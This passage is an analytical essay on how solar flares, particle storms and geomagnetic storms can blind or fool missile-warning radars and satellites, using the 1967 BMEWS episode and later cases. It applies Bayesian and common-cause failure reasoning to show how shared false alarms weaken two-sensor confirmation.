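Most large eruptions begin with a flare, an explosion that gives off X-rays, radio waves and visible light. All of these take about eight minutes to reach Earth, so forecasters see the flare just as its effects begin. The effects occur almost entirely on the sunlit side and usually last between a few minutes and an hour or two.

A solar radio burst is a surge of radio noise from the Sun that can drown out a radar's echoes. A warning radar needs a very sensitive receiver to detect the extremely faint echo from a missile thousands of kilometres away, and that receiver also picks up the Sun when it is in the antenna's view. Air Force Space Command wrote in *Space Environmental Impacts on DoD Operations* (1997) that a flare can raise the Sun's radio output by a factor of tens of thousands at some frequencies. A burst can also overwhelm the signal from a satellite that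 is in front of the Sun, and weaken GPS and other satellite navigation signals. Warning satellites would still detect rocket plumes, because their infrared detectors don't respond to radio waves.

The flare's X-rays ionise the air 50 to 90 kilometres up, knocking electrons off its atoms. This ionised layer absorbs high-frequency (HF) radio, the short-wave band that aircraft use to communicate beyond the horizon. Warning radars use much higher frequencies, which the layer absorbs far less unless something such as a nuclear explosion ionises it much more heavily.

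The fast particles are mostly protons. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) reports that they can reach Earth in as little as 20 minutes and keep coming for days. Earth's magnetic field guides them towards the poles, where they ionise the air and can black out HF radio. This again has little effect on warning radars, but the particles hit satellites directly. A proton can flip a stored bit in a computer's memory, damage a component, leave a false signal in a sensor or disorient a satellite that steers by the stars.

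There is little public evidence of how protons affect infrared warning sensors. The closest illustration is *X5 flare and aurora* (2025), from SIDC, a solar forecasting centre at the Royal Observatory of Belgium. It includes images from SOHO, a spacecraft that photographs the Sun, that show particles striking the camera's pixels in the hours after a flare. A particle hit normally appears in a single image, while a rocket plume lasts for minutes and moves along a path, so software should be able to reject most hits. Many hits at once would still make a faint plume harder to find.

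The magnetised gas cloud, or coronal mass ejection, is the slowest to arrive. The fastest clouds take about a day and most take two to four. When one hits Earth's magnetic field, it can set off a geomagnetic storm that lasts several days and produces strong auroras. The ionised air in an aurora reflects radar pulses, and extra electrons along the beam's path bend and slow the pulses, so the radar shows objects in the wrong place. Air Force Space Command listed false reports of missile launches among the possible results, and said better screening software had made them much rarer but had not eliminated them.

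The cloud also affects satellites. In geosynchronous orbit, where six of the American infrared warning satellites operate, the density of charged particles can rise by a factor of 10 to 1,000 within tens of minutes. Electric charge can build up on a spacecraft and then discharge through its electronics, and irregular patches of ionised air make satellite signals fade or drop out. The storm also heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in low orbits. During a severe storm in March 1989, trackers lost more than 1,300 objects and took almost a week to find them all again, which presumably made it harder for radar crews to tell old satellites from new objects.

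| What arrives | Delay and duration | Warning radars | Infrared satellites | Radio links and satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio burst | 8 minutes; lasts minutes to tens of minutes | Noise or false echoes if the Sun is in view | Detectors keep working; link to the ground at risk if the Sun is behind the satellite | Weaker GPS reception on the sunlit side |
| X-rays | 8 minutes; last up to an hour or two | Little effect | Little effect | HF radio fades on the sunlit side |
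| Fast particles | 20 minutes to a few hours; last hours to days | Little effect | False readings, memory errors, disorientation | HF radio fails near the poles |
| Gas cloud | 1 to 4 days; storm lasts hours to days | Clutter, false detections, position errors | Electrical charging, interrupted data links | HF, satellite links and GPS all degrade |

Losing one type of sensor is enough to defeat dual phenomenology. During a radio burst, infrared satellites could report a launch that the radars can't confirm or rule out. During a particle storm, the radars would work normally, but the satellites might report more false events than usual. HF radio is the most exposed, since X-rays, particles and gas clouds each disrupt it. In 1967, it was the main way to recall American bombers.

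### The radars that the Sun jammed

On 23 May 1967 an unusually large and complex group of sunspots produced three flares within a few hours. Snyder, the solar forecaster on duty at NORAD, had noted in that morning's briefing that the sunspots might interfere with communications. The later flares came with the largest radio burst recorded in the twentieth century. It reached 373,000 solar flux units (SFU), the standard measure of solar radio noise, at 606 MHz. On an ordinary day the Sun produces about 75 SFU at around 1,000 MHz.

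The BMEWS radars stood at three sites, in Alaska, Greenland and northern England. They operated at 440 MHz and gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Eight days earlier, NORAD had accepted a major upgrade as fully operational. It was close to midsummer, when the far north has nearly 24 hours of daylight and the Sun stays low enough for a radar watching the horizon to pick it up. Knipp and colleagues calculated that the Sun was visible from all three sites and that the Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it. Nobody measured solar noise at 440 MHz, but the burst was off the scale at 184 MHz and broke records at 606 MHz, so they consider it virtually certain that the noise was also extreme at the radars' frequency.

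The three radars were thousands of kilometres apart, so no ordinary equipment fault would have affected them all at once. The interference must have looked deliberate to officers who didn't know about the flare. Commanders suspected Soviet jamming, which they regarded as a potential act of war, and Strategic Air Command prepared bombers to take off.

Staff at NORAD's command post asked its solar forecasters whether anything was happening on the Sun. Snyder remembers replying, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," before giving the details. An observatory in New Mexico had seen the flares, and one in Massachusetts had recorded the radio noise. NORAD also learned that all three radar sites were in sunlight, as AGU's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) recounts. The interference then weakened as the solar noise weakened, which is strong evidence of a solar cause because a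 Soviet jammer would have had no reason to follow the Sun's output. But such evidence takes time to collect, and it can't rule out incoming missiles, since an attacker could strike while the Sun is interfering with the radars.

The bombers stayed on the ground, but if they had taken off, the same eruption would have made them difficult to recall. Strategic Air Command controlled its aircraft mainly by HF radio, which the X-rays were already disrupting across the sunlit side of the Earth. Crews trained to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall. Protons began to black out HF radio over the Arctic that evening. The gas clouds arrived after about 40 hours and set off one of the strongest geomagnetic storms on record, with auroras as far south as New Mexico.

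By 26 May the effects were overlapping. That day, a civilian forecasting centre reported that the proton event and a very severe magnetic storm were continuing, and that more major flares were likely within 12 hours. The day before, the storm had squeezed Earth's magnetic field inwards so far that a satellite in geosynchronous orbit spent more than three hours outside its protection. The United States had no infrared warning satellites in service yet. Today, its radars and six of its infrared satellites could face all these effects within the same few days.

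### Was it the "brink of war"?

The phrase comes from the headline of a press release by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), which publishes the journal that carried Knipp and colleagues' article. Knipp and colleagues' own wording is a little more careful. Later retellings have gone further, and Astronomy's *May 23, 1967* (2026) says the military took the interference for an incoming Soviet attack. Knipp and colleagues describe suspected jamming, which is serious but different from a report of missiles.

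The documentary evidence is thin and comes mostly from a passage in a 1995 conference paper by Citrone. The passage originates in unclassified Air Weather Service documents from the early 1980s. It says the service told NORAD about the storm in real time, but outside agencies were unaware of it and "made uninformed decisions". It calls the episode a "near incident" and mentions "drastic impacts" on the warning systems, but gives no details of the decisions. The Air Weather Service also had an interest in the story because it showed why the Air Force needed solar forecasters.

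The account of the bombers rests entirely on memory. Knipp and colleagues, several of whom are retired Air Weather Service officers, rely on recollections and on online memorial tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who led the forecasters and died in late 2015. Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, writes that there are no detailed accounts of what each bomber base did, though some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway.

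Al Buckles, a controller at Strategic Air Command's headquarters that day, told National Geographic, for *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967*, about a conference call with NORAD and the Pentagon while bombers waited for orders. He recalled that his team settled on a natural cause after about ten minutes and that nobody telephoned the President. In Pratt's account, commanders were confident of the solar explanation within an hour. The two accounts may describe different steps, or one memory may be wrong after almost 50 years. Buckles's account makes the bomber preparations more believable because he worked outside the weather service and had no stake in the forecasters' reputation.

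The suggestion that the news reached President Johnson has weaker support. Knipp infers it from Citrone's remark that the warning systems bear on decisions "at the highest levels of the US government". That remark is about the systems' purpose and doesn't show that anyone told Johnson about this episode.

We can therefore be fairly confident that a solar radio burst disrupted the radars and that forecasters quickly explained it to NORAD. Strategic Air Command probably also prepared some bombers, but it often rehearsed getting crews to their aircraft and had crews start their engines during the false alarms of June 1980. There is no public evidence that anyone considered launching a nuclear attack. "Near incident" describes the known facts better than "brink of war". More official records might change that assessment, and Knipp has said she hopes they will become accessible.

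### False targets since 1967

Solar noise can also create false missile tracks on radar. On 15 July 2002, shortly after a strong flare, a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning it had displayed several incoming objects that didn't exist. Knipp and colleagues found this in the Air Weather Service's online history, which also records that military forecasters had issued a warning based on the flare. The entry doesn't include the radar's name or how long the disturbance lasted. It may still be the most important public record on this subject after 1967, because false tracks are likely to alarm officers more than noise does.

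In the best-measured case, on 4 November 2015, air traffic radars in Sweden, Belgium and Norway showed ghost aircraft in straight lines pointing towards the Sun. The Belgian ghosts appeared between 14:19 and 14:34 and again between 14:46 and 14:49. Marqué, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Solar radio emission as a disturbance of aeronautical radionavigation*, found that solar radio noise peaked in almost the same two periods, reaching about 157,000 solar flux units near the radars' frequency. They calculated that a radar pointing at the Sun would have received about 2,500 times the noise level at which interference starts to matter.

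The consequences depended on the equipment. In Belgium, software filtered out the ghosts and traffic continued. In Sweden, some stations became overloaded and lost or delayed real tracks, and the authorities partly closed the airspace over the south of the country. These radars receive replies from aircraft transponders and differ from missile-warning radars in many ways, so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, the case shows one cause producing the same false picture in three countries at once. A system that treated agreement between radars as confirmation would have assigned the ghosts higher confidence.

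It also shows how easily people can pick the wrong solar explanation. Early reports blamed a geomagnetic storm, though geomagnetic activity was unremarkable that day. The flare was moderate, of a strength the Sun reaches or exceeds about 31 times a year, and the radio burst came half an hour after the flare's X-rays peaked. Routine monitoring at 1,415 MHz recorded just 5,800 SFU, so the danger to the radars went unnoticed. An operator checking the usual measurements would have found little to suggest that the Sun was responsible.

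Solar radio bursts above 100,000 solar flux units between 1,000 and 1,700 MHz occur about every eight months when the Sun is most active and about every three years when it is quietest. Marqué and colleagues estimate that an air traffic radar at a given place is vulnerable for only about a sixth of the day, around sunrise and sunset, which would make damaging bursts about six times rarer there. That reduction wouldn't apply to a radar in the Arctic in early summer, when the Sun can stay low for most of the day. Figures for warning radars at 440 MHz would be more useful, but the published survey results cover a different band.

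### The storms of May 2024 and November 2025

Scientists usually rate geomagnetic storms by the Dst index, which tracks how far a storm weakens the magnetic field at the Earth's surface. The storm of May 2024 reached −406 nanoteslas (nT), according to *CosmicDancePro* (2026), a study of how storms affect satellite orbits and connections. It was slightly stronger than the 1967 storm, which reached −387 nT. *Impacts of the Extreme Gannon Geomagnetic Storm of May 2024* (2025), an editorial introducing research on the storm, cites work on satellite drag, GPS positioning and electric currents in Mexico's power grid. It also cites a study of high-energy protons that reached the ground on 11 May, the day the geomagnetic storm peaked. Because protons travel much faster than the gas clouds that caused the storm, they almost certainly came from a later eruption.

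In November 2025 one group of sunspots produced four large flares in six days, and instruments recorded the overlap in more detail. The strongest flare peaked at 10:04 UTC on 11 November. Its radio burst reached 53,000 SFU at 1,415 MHz, compared with 85,100 SFU at that frequency in May 1967, and strong HF blackouts followed over Africa and Europe. *Ground Level Enhancement (GLE#77) in the gamma-ray component* (2026) reports that instruments on the ground detected the protons between 10:10 and 10:20. A few hours later, according to ESA, two gas clouds from earlier eruptions reached Earth and caused a geomagnetic storm. *CosmicDancePro* gives the storm's peak as −217 nT, while the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT, 2025) gives nearly −250 nT. The cloud from the strongest flare arrived the next evening.

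Radio waves, protons and gas clouds all reached Earth within about a day and a half, and the first gas clouds did not come from the flare that produced the radio burst. An operator trying to explain a faulty sensor would have had to keep track of at least three eruptions.

The particle event was the strongest at ground level since December 2006. The University of Surrey estimated that aircraft electronics could have had about 60 memory errors per hour in each gigabyte at the peak, according to The Watchers (2025). The largest such event on record, in February 1956, was about 60 times as intense, according to *Rare solar flare caused radiation in Earth's atmosphere to spike*. If errors rose in proportion, an event that size would cause about one error per second in each gigabyte. The atmosphere doesn't protect satellites, but their designers allow for radiation and can include memory that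 corrects single flipped bits.

There is no public account of how missile-warning sensors performed during either storm. The time of day probably spared most of the American radars from the radio burst of November 2025. It was night in California, Massachusetts and Alaska, and the Greenland site was already in winter darkness, so only the British radar had the Sun above its horizon. A burst at the same hour in June would have reached the Arctic radars too.

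### How much notice forecasters can give

Forecasters can say that a complex group of sunspots makes a radio burst more likely, as Snyder did in 1967, but they can't predict when one will come or at which frequencies. In 1997, Air Force Space Command's standard was to report a burst within seven minutes of its start. A report by then would help officers who are still arguing about possible jamming, but seven minutes is more than half the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine, and the burst might already be over.

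The report also has to cover the right frequency. In 2016 the US Air Force's network of solar radio telescopes made its main measurements at eight fixed frequencies, including 410 and 610 MHz. A radar at 440 MHz is close to the first of these, so the network would probably detect a repeat of the 1967 event. A wider gap is riskier because the noise can vary sharply with frequency. In the 2015 burst, it was about 30 times stronger at 1,060 MHz than at 1,415 MHz.

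Forecasters get slightly more warning of particles. The 20-minute minimum is measured from the eruption, and the flare's light takes eight of those minutes to reach Earth. In November 2025, detectors on the ground registered the protons only 6 to 16 minutes after the flare's peak. Most flares send no such particles, so a forecaster who warned of them after every large flare would raise many false alarms. Ben Clewer of the Surrey team says scientists don't understand well why some flares send them.

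Gas clouds leave much more time. The cloud from the flare of 11 November took almost 33 hours to reach Earth, and ESA (2025) recorded its arrival at 18:50 UTC on 12 November. Forecasters had expected it as early as 16:00, according to Poollicht.be's *X5.1 solar flare, G4 geomagnetic storm watch* (2025). They predicted its timing better than its strength. The US forecast allowed for a "severe" storm, but conditions after the cloud's arrival reached only "strong", one level lower. A cloud's effect depends heavily on the direction of its magnetic field, which forecasters can't measure reliably until the cloud reaches a spacecraft near Earth.

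The newest spacecraft for this purpose is SOLAR-1, run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It launched in September 2025 and began operational service on 10 June 2026, as announced in NOAA's *SOLAR-1 Transition to Operations on June 10, 2026* (2026). It is the first American satellite built solely for continuous operational monitoring of space weather. It sits about 1.6 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun, where it watches for gas clouds leaving the Sun and measures the passing solar wind. A cloud moving at 1,000 kilometres per second, about the speed of the solar wind when the November cloud arrived, would travel from the satellite to Earth in 27 minutes.

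SOLAR-1 can't provide the same help with radio bursts, the effect most likely to blind a warning radar, because radio waves pass the satellite only about five seconds before they reach Earth. The useful information for both officers and AI systems is therefore a quick and accurate measurement of what the Sun is doing now.

### What is secret about hardening

Hardening means designing equipment to withstand radiation or interference. American warning satellites are probably well hardened, because they have to work during a nuclear war, and protection against radiation from nuclear weapons also helps against solar particles. But Air Force Space Command reported in a 1997 handbook that designers had begun to build new satellites with less of this protection as the nuclear threat seemed to recede. It also warned that newer electronics, which run on lower voltages, are easier to disrupt. The handbook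 is older than the infrared satellites now in service and doesn't show whether the trend affected them.

The military hasn't published the figures that matter most, which are the particle level at which its infrared satellites start to report false events and how often solar storms have interrupted their data. Of the low-orbit satellites now in development, those that pass near the poles will encounter more particles, and all of them will face more drag during geomagnetic storms.

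The radars are just as hard to assess. A modern radar that steers its beam electronically can, if designed to, suppress noise from one direction and keep watching the rest of the sky. It would then lose only a patch of sky around the Sun, a much smaller problem than NORAD faced in 1967. There is no public information on whether the current warning radars can do this during an extreme burst. Even for civilian air traffic radars, Marqué and colleagues couldn't obtain detailed specifications and had to work from generic interference limits.

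## How much is a second sensor worth if both can fail together?

A second sensor is valuable if it usually stays quiet when the first one gives a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how valuable. It needs two inputs. The base rate is how probable an attack is before anyone considers the current sensor reports. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if there is an attack than if there is none. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false (a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25):

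odds of attack after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A report that is equally probable with or without an attack has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds of an attack. A second report's likelihood ratio also multiplies the odds, but it has to take the first report into account. If both reports could have the same innocent cause, the second is worth less, sometimes thousands of times less.

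### The same two alarms, three answers

The numbers here are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the probability of an attack in a given hour is one in a million. An infrared system and a radar each detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and each gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000.

If only one sensor gives an alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900. That is strong evidence, but the prior odds of an attack are one in a million, so the alarm raises the probability to only about 1 per cent. This is because false alarms are about a hundred times as common as attacks.

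If both sensors give an alarm and their errors are independent, the second alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900 again. The odds of attack become 0.000001 × 9,900 × 9,900, or about 98 to 1, and this 99 per cent probability is the numerical case for dual phenomenology.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that triggers both. Testing each sensor separately would show no change in its performance. But both would now give a false alarm together in about one hour in 100,000, compared with one in 100 million if they were independent. The likelihood ratio for the pair drops to about 98,000, and the probability of attack when both alarms sound drops to 9 per cent. Once the first alarm has sounded, the second multiplies the odds of attack by about 10 instead of 9,900.

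Finally, suppose a severe solar storm raises the chance of a shared false alarm to 1 per cent for that hour. The pair's likelihood ratio is now 98, and the probability of attack is about 0.01 per cent. The second alarm adds almost nothing, because a storm that triggers one sensor also triggers the other. A program that multiplied the sensors' usual likelihood ratios without allowing for a shared cause would display a 99 per cent probability of attack in all three cases.

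Shared causes of failure also make it less reassuring when neither sensor reports an attack. Both sensors will miss about one attack in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but about one in 1,000 if a tenth of their misses have a shared cause.

### Why a third sensor may not help

If the same cause can also trigger a third sensor, an alarm from that sensor leaves the probability of an attack almost unchanged at 9 per cent. The probability falls slightly because the third sensor would miss one real attack in a hundred, while the shared cause always triggers it. In the storm, the probability stays at about 0.01 per cent however many exposed sensors sound an alarm.

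A third sensor that the cause cannot reach would raise the probability from 9 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Even a sensor that missed a tenth of attacks and gave a false alarm in one hour out of 100 would raise it to about 90 per cent. A mediocre sensor with different weaknesses is therefore worth far more here than an excellent one with the same weakness.

Software that assumes a shared cause always triggers every exposed sensor could mistake a sensor's failure to confirm an attack for evidence of one. In the example, if the third sensor is exposed to the shared cause but stays silent, the probability of attack rises from 9 to about 55 per cent, because under that assumption one silent sensor rules the shared cause out. Real causes can affect exposed sensors differently. The solar burst of November 2015 created ghost aircraft on some radars and overloaded others.

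Extra sensors also help less if their data pass through the same software. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper on nuclear reactors, Wyman and Johnson observe that common-mode hardware failures are often spread out in time, which gives operators a chance to cope. Identical software running in identical systems can fail everywhere at once.

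### Where the "one in ten" comes from

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures beta (β). In the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s, a component's failure rate λ is the sum of (1 − β)λ, for failures that affect only that component, and βλ, for failures that affect all the similar components together. With a beta of 0.1, one failure in ten is shared. The model is the most commonly used one for common-cause failure in industrial safety systems (Rahimi and Rausand, 2013, *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*), probably because it adds only one number to the calculation.

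Engineers estimate beta in two main ways. For a system still being designed, they answer a list of questions, such as whether the components share a manufacturer, a location or a maintenance crew, and convert the answers into a beta. Once a system has been running for long enough, they can count its failures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They recommended betas of between 11 and 20 per cent, two to four times the values in the industry's earlier handbook. For fire and gas detectors, the equipment most like a warning sensor, the recommended value rose from 7 to 15 per cent.

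So one in ten is a reasonable number for an example, but these figures don't transfer directly to missile warning. Hauge and colleagues counted detectors that would have failed to respond to a fire or a leak, and false alarms may have a different beta. They also compared components of the same kind. An infrared satellite and a radar have much less in common, which should lower their beta, though a shared computer behind them would raise it again. The figures are also averages, and the installations varied widely: for certain types of equipment, some of the six had no shared failures and others had very many.

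The nuclear power industry has better records. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of shared failures at American reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It uses the database for a more flexible model, which avoids the all-or-nothing assumption by estimating separately how often two, three or more components fail together. Two analysts check the coding of every event, but Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) concede in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* that deciding what counts as a shared failure still takes engineering judgement.

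The newest estimates show that the shared fraction depends heavily on the cause. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted failures into five groups of causes. Their starting estimates for environmental causes, which include electromagnetic interference, radiation and "acts of nature", were two to three times the general average. When one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, the other fails with it in about 1 per cent of cases overall, but in 3.5 per cent when the cause is environmental. Even a perfectly measured long-run average beta would therefore be the wrong number to use during a solar storm.

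Good records may not be enough either. The database contains 164 shared failures from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for reactors but leaves analysts with less data. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, warns that analysts' starting assumptions dominate many of the cause-specific estimates. Warning systems have far fewer components than the reactor fleet, and AI models in them would have no service record. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, have begun to extend the analysis to software, with separate groups for components that share an input, a functional requirement or a design. Under that scheme, two AI models with different designs would still belong in the same group if they took in the same corrupted data.

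### When a sensor goes blind

So far we have assumed that the sensors are working. Suppose the infrared system gives an alarm that puts the probability of attack at 1 per cent, but the radar detects nothing. If the radar is working and a missile would already be above its horizon, its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01 and cuts the probability to about 0.01 per cent. If the radar is blind, it would be silent with or without an attack, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 1 per cent. Mistaking a blind radar for a working one would therefore make an attack look about a hundred times less likely than it is.

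Losing the radars may itself be evidence of an attack, because an attacker has good reason to jam or sabotage them first. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that during the Cold War NORAD considered sabotage and jamming "serious enough to justify treating an outage as a positive indication of attack" in a nuclear crisis. Blair also says NORAD gave equal weight to infrared, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified high confidence. Taken literally, these two rules mean that alarming intelligence and a radar outage could have produced a high-confidence assessment of attack without any sensor detecting a missile. Russian practice was somewhat similar, since an attack on key parts of the warning system could count as the start of a first strike.

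Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attackers would blind the radar first, and that without an attack the radar goes blind for no known reason in one hour out of 1,000. An unexplained outage then has a likelihood ratio of about 500, which raises the probability of attack from one in a million to 0.05 per cent. In a crisis, with a base rate of one in 1,000 per hour, an outage raises the probability to 33 per cent, while an alarm from one sensor would raise it to 91 per cent. So NORAD was right to treat an unexplained outage as evidence of attack, but on these numbers it should not have treated one as equivalent to an alarm.

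Now suppose an observatory reports a solar radio burst that has a 90 per cent chance of blinding the radar on its own. An attack would raise the chance of an outage to 95 per cent, because the attacker might blind the radar even if the burst did not. The likelihood ratio of the outage therefore falls from 500 to 1.06. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because one known cause removes most of the reason to suspect another. NORAD's solar forecasters explained away the jammed radars in this way in May 1967. News of the burst returns the probability of attack to roughly the base rate but no lower, since a burst does nothing to stop an attack that is already under way.

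This reasoning assumes that attacks are no more likely during a burst than at any other time, which would be false if attackers waited for bursts. If such bursts occur in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months, and one attacker in ten would wait for one, a burst is about 1,000 times as probable in an hour with an attack as in an hour without one. The probability of attack during a burst and outage is then 0.1 per cent, about twice the figure for an unexplained outage. If only one attacker in 1,000 would wait, that probability is about 0.001 per cent.

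The lower figure seems closer to the truth for radio bursts. Nobody can forecast them, so an attacker waiting for one would have to keep forces ready to fire for months. The burst might well be over before an ICBM arrived, and satellites would still detect the launch. A geomagnetic storm is easier to exploit, because forecasters usually see the gas cloud coming a day or more ahead and the disturbance can last for days. Officers should therefore find a geomagnetic storm a less reassuring explanation than a radio burst, particularly in a crisis.

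### Published estimates of war by false alarm

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used false-alarm data from NORAD to estimate that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning in a serious crisis, meaning on sensor reports alone, before any warhead had exploded. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so their figure is not an annual risk.

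Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual risk of a war between the United States and Russia that starts because one of them wrongly believes it is under attack. Their model multiplies the rate at which American officers held threat conferences from 1977 to 1983 by the probability that an alarm reaches the country's leader and the probability that the leader launches. It assumes that Russia's system behaves similarly. Since most of these inputs are uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The mean result was 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

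In this model, an alarm during a crisis becomes dangerous if officers have not resolved it before the leader has to decide. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time to resolve an alarm. For an American president launching on warning, the most likely decision time is about 20 minutes for an apparent ICBM attack and a little over three minutes for an apparent attack from submarines. With those values, officers would fail to resolve about 0.3 per cent of apparent ICBM attacks in time, but about 40 per cent of apparent attacks from submarines. This helps explain why crises account for roughly half the risk in the main version of the model, though they take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

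The model deals with dependence between sensors only indirectly. It is based on recorded conferences, so it includes the shared failures that caused some of them, such as the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980. But it treats alarms as independent events arriving at a constant average rate, and real alarms can come in clusters. The June 1980 fault produced false missile warnings on two nights three days apart, and a series of solar eruptions could disturb sensors repeatedly for a week. Barrett and colleagues also assume that alarms are no more frequent in a crisis, though both sides would then be moving forces and watching each other more closely. They acknowledge these assumptions, which probably make the estimate too low.

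A different assumption pushes the estimate up. No leader has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so nobody has data on how likely that is. Barrett and colleagues use a formula that assumes nearly complete ignorance. It gives an average launch probability of one in three outside a crisis, where they count the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the one relevant case, and one in two during a crisis, where they have no relevant cases. The evidence from 1995 doesn't suggest that the chance of Yeltsin launching was anywhere near one in three, so the calm-period half of the 2 per cent is probably too high.

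Other estimates are similar, though they cover nuclear war from every cause. Barrett and colleagues report that the engineer Martin Hellman puts the risk at around 1 per cent a year. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, calculates that the chance over 66 years was above 50 per cent, or slightly more than 1 per cent a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these researchers depend on the same few Cold War incidents, and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. The US government may not have a better figure. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, wrote that it appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war.

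### What if nobody knows the numbers?

The base rate of attack and the rate at which sensors fail together are largely unknown. A base rate of one in a million per hour is 0.9 per cent a year, close to Hellman's estimate, but his figure includes wars that start by mistake. The rate of deliberate attack is presumably lower than that in calm times and much higher in a crisis. The table therefore shows how the probability of attack after two alarms changes over a wide range of base rates and joint failure rates, with the rest of the example unchanged.

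| Shared false alarms | Base rate 1 in 100 million per hour | Base rate 1 in a million per hour | Base rate 1 in 10,000 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 false alarms | 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 false alarms | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 in 10 false alarms | 0.03% | 3% | 77% |
| Severe storm (1% chance in the hour) | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Some conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. During the severe storm, two alarms never justify a probability above 1 per cent, even across a 10,000-fold range of base rates. If one false alarm in ten is shared, two alarms mean very little in calm times but a great deal in a severe crisis. In the middle column, however, the probability ranges from 3 to 99 per cent depending on a fraction that nobody has published, so a single confident figure would be misleading.

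When more than about one in a hundred false alarms are shared by both sensors, independent errors coincide too rarely to matter much. The odds of an attack when both sensors alarm are then roughly the rate of attacks divided by the rate of shared false alarms. With one attack and ten shared false alarms per million hours, the odds are about one to ten.

With a base rate of one in a million, the 99 per cent figure holds only if shared false alarms occur less than about once in 100 million hours, or once in 11,000 years. No warning system has run long enough to test that. The American system had two serious alarms from shared equipment in the 18 months to June 1980, about one every 6,600 hours. NORAD has since changed that equipment, and the June displays didn't look like a consistent attack, so the old rate is a poor guide to today's. But the rate would have to have fallen by a factor of about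 15,000 for two alarms to justify 99 per cent confidence in calm times.

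## How should the system represent inputs it cannot trust?

A display with only two states, "attack seen" and "nothing seen", cannot show when a sensor is unable to see. A radar swamped by solar noise and a radar watching an empty sky both report no missiles, but only the second report is evidence against an attack. The software needs a third state, "cannot see", and has to assign one of the three states to each sensor's report before combining the reports.

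A radar might lose only the patch of sky around the Sun, or still detect large objects there but miss small ones. The software should therefore estimate how well each sensor is working in each direction, and keep updating those estimates. It should also distinguish a sensor that misses real objects from one that shows objects that aren't there, like the ghost aircraft of November 2015. An alarm from the second kind is only weak evidence of an attack.

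### How to tell whether a sensor can see

Few details of the health checks on today's warning sensors are public. Engineers can choose from five main kinds of check, and each can miss something.

| Check | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Whether the electronics respond normally | Problems outside the equipment, such as jamming or solar noise |
| Known star or satellite | The whole chain from the sky to the screen | Problems in other directions, or with fainter objects |
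| Injected test target | Everything after the point of injection | Problems before that point, such as a damaged antenna |
| Cross-check against physics | Whether a reading fits related measurements | Errors that shift all the measurements consistently |
| Outside data, such as solar observations | Whether a known cause of trouble is present | Causes that nobody monitors |

Known objects make the best test because their signals take the same route as a missile's. An infrared satellite should detect catalogued stars in its field of view, and a radar should detect catalogued satellites as they pass. Noise would hide the smallest satellites first, so the smallest one a radar still tracks is a rough measure of the radar's remaining sensitivity. The check is less reliable during a geomagnetic storm, when satellites drift from their predicted positions and a healthy radar may search for them in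 the wrong place.

Injected targets are more flexible, since engineers can make them resemble a missile. They are also risky. In November 1979, simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's live displays and caused a false alarm. Each injected target therefore needs a label that stays attached through all later processing.

Cross-checks against physics can catch a fault that all the sensors of one type share. Nuclear reactors need such checks because their duplicate sensors are often the same model, exposed to the same heat and radiation. Yin, Xu and Pang, in *Online intelligent fault diagnosis of redundant sensors in PWR based on artificial*, trained a neural network to estimate the pressure in part of a reactor's cooling system from five other quantities, including core power, coolant temperature and steam flow. If all the pressure sensors drift together, they still agree with each other but no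 longer match the estimate. Gravity can provide a similar check in missile warning, because a missile whose engines have stopped follows a predictable arc and a false echo that stays lined up with the Sun does not.

### How one failed check should affect every sensor

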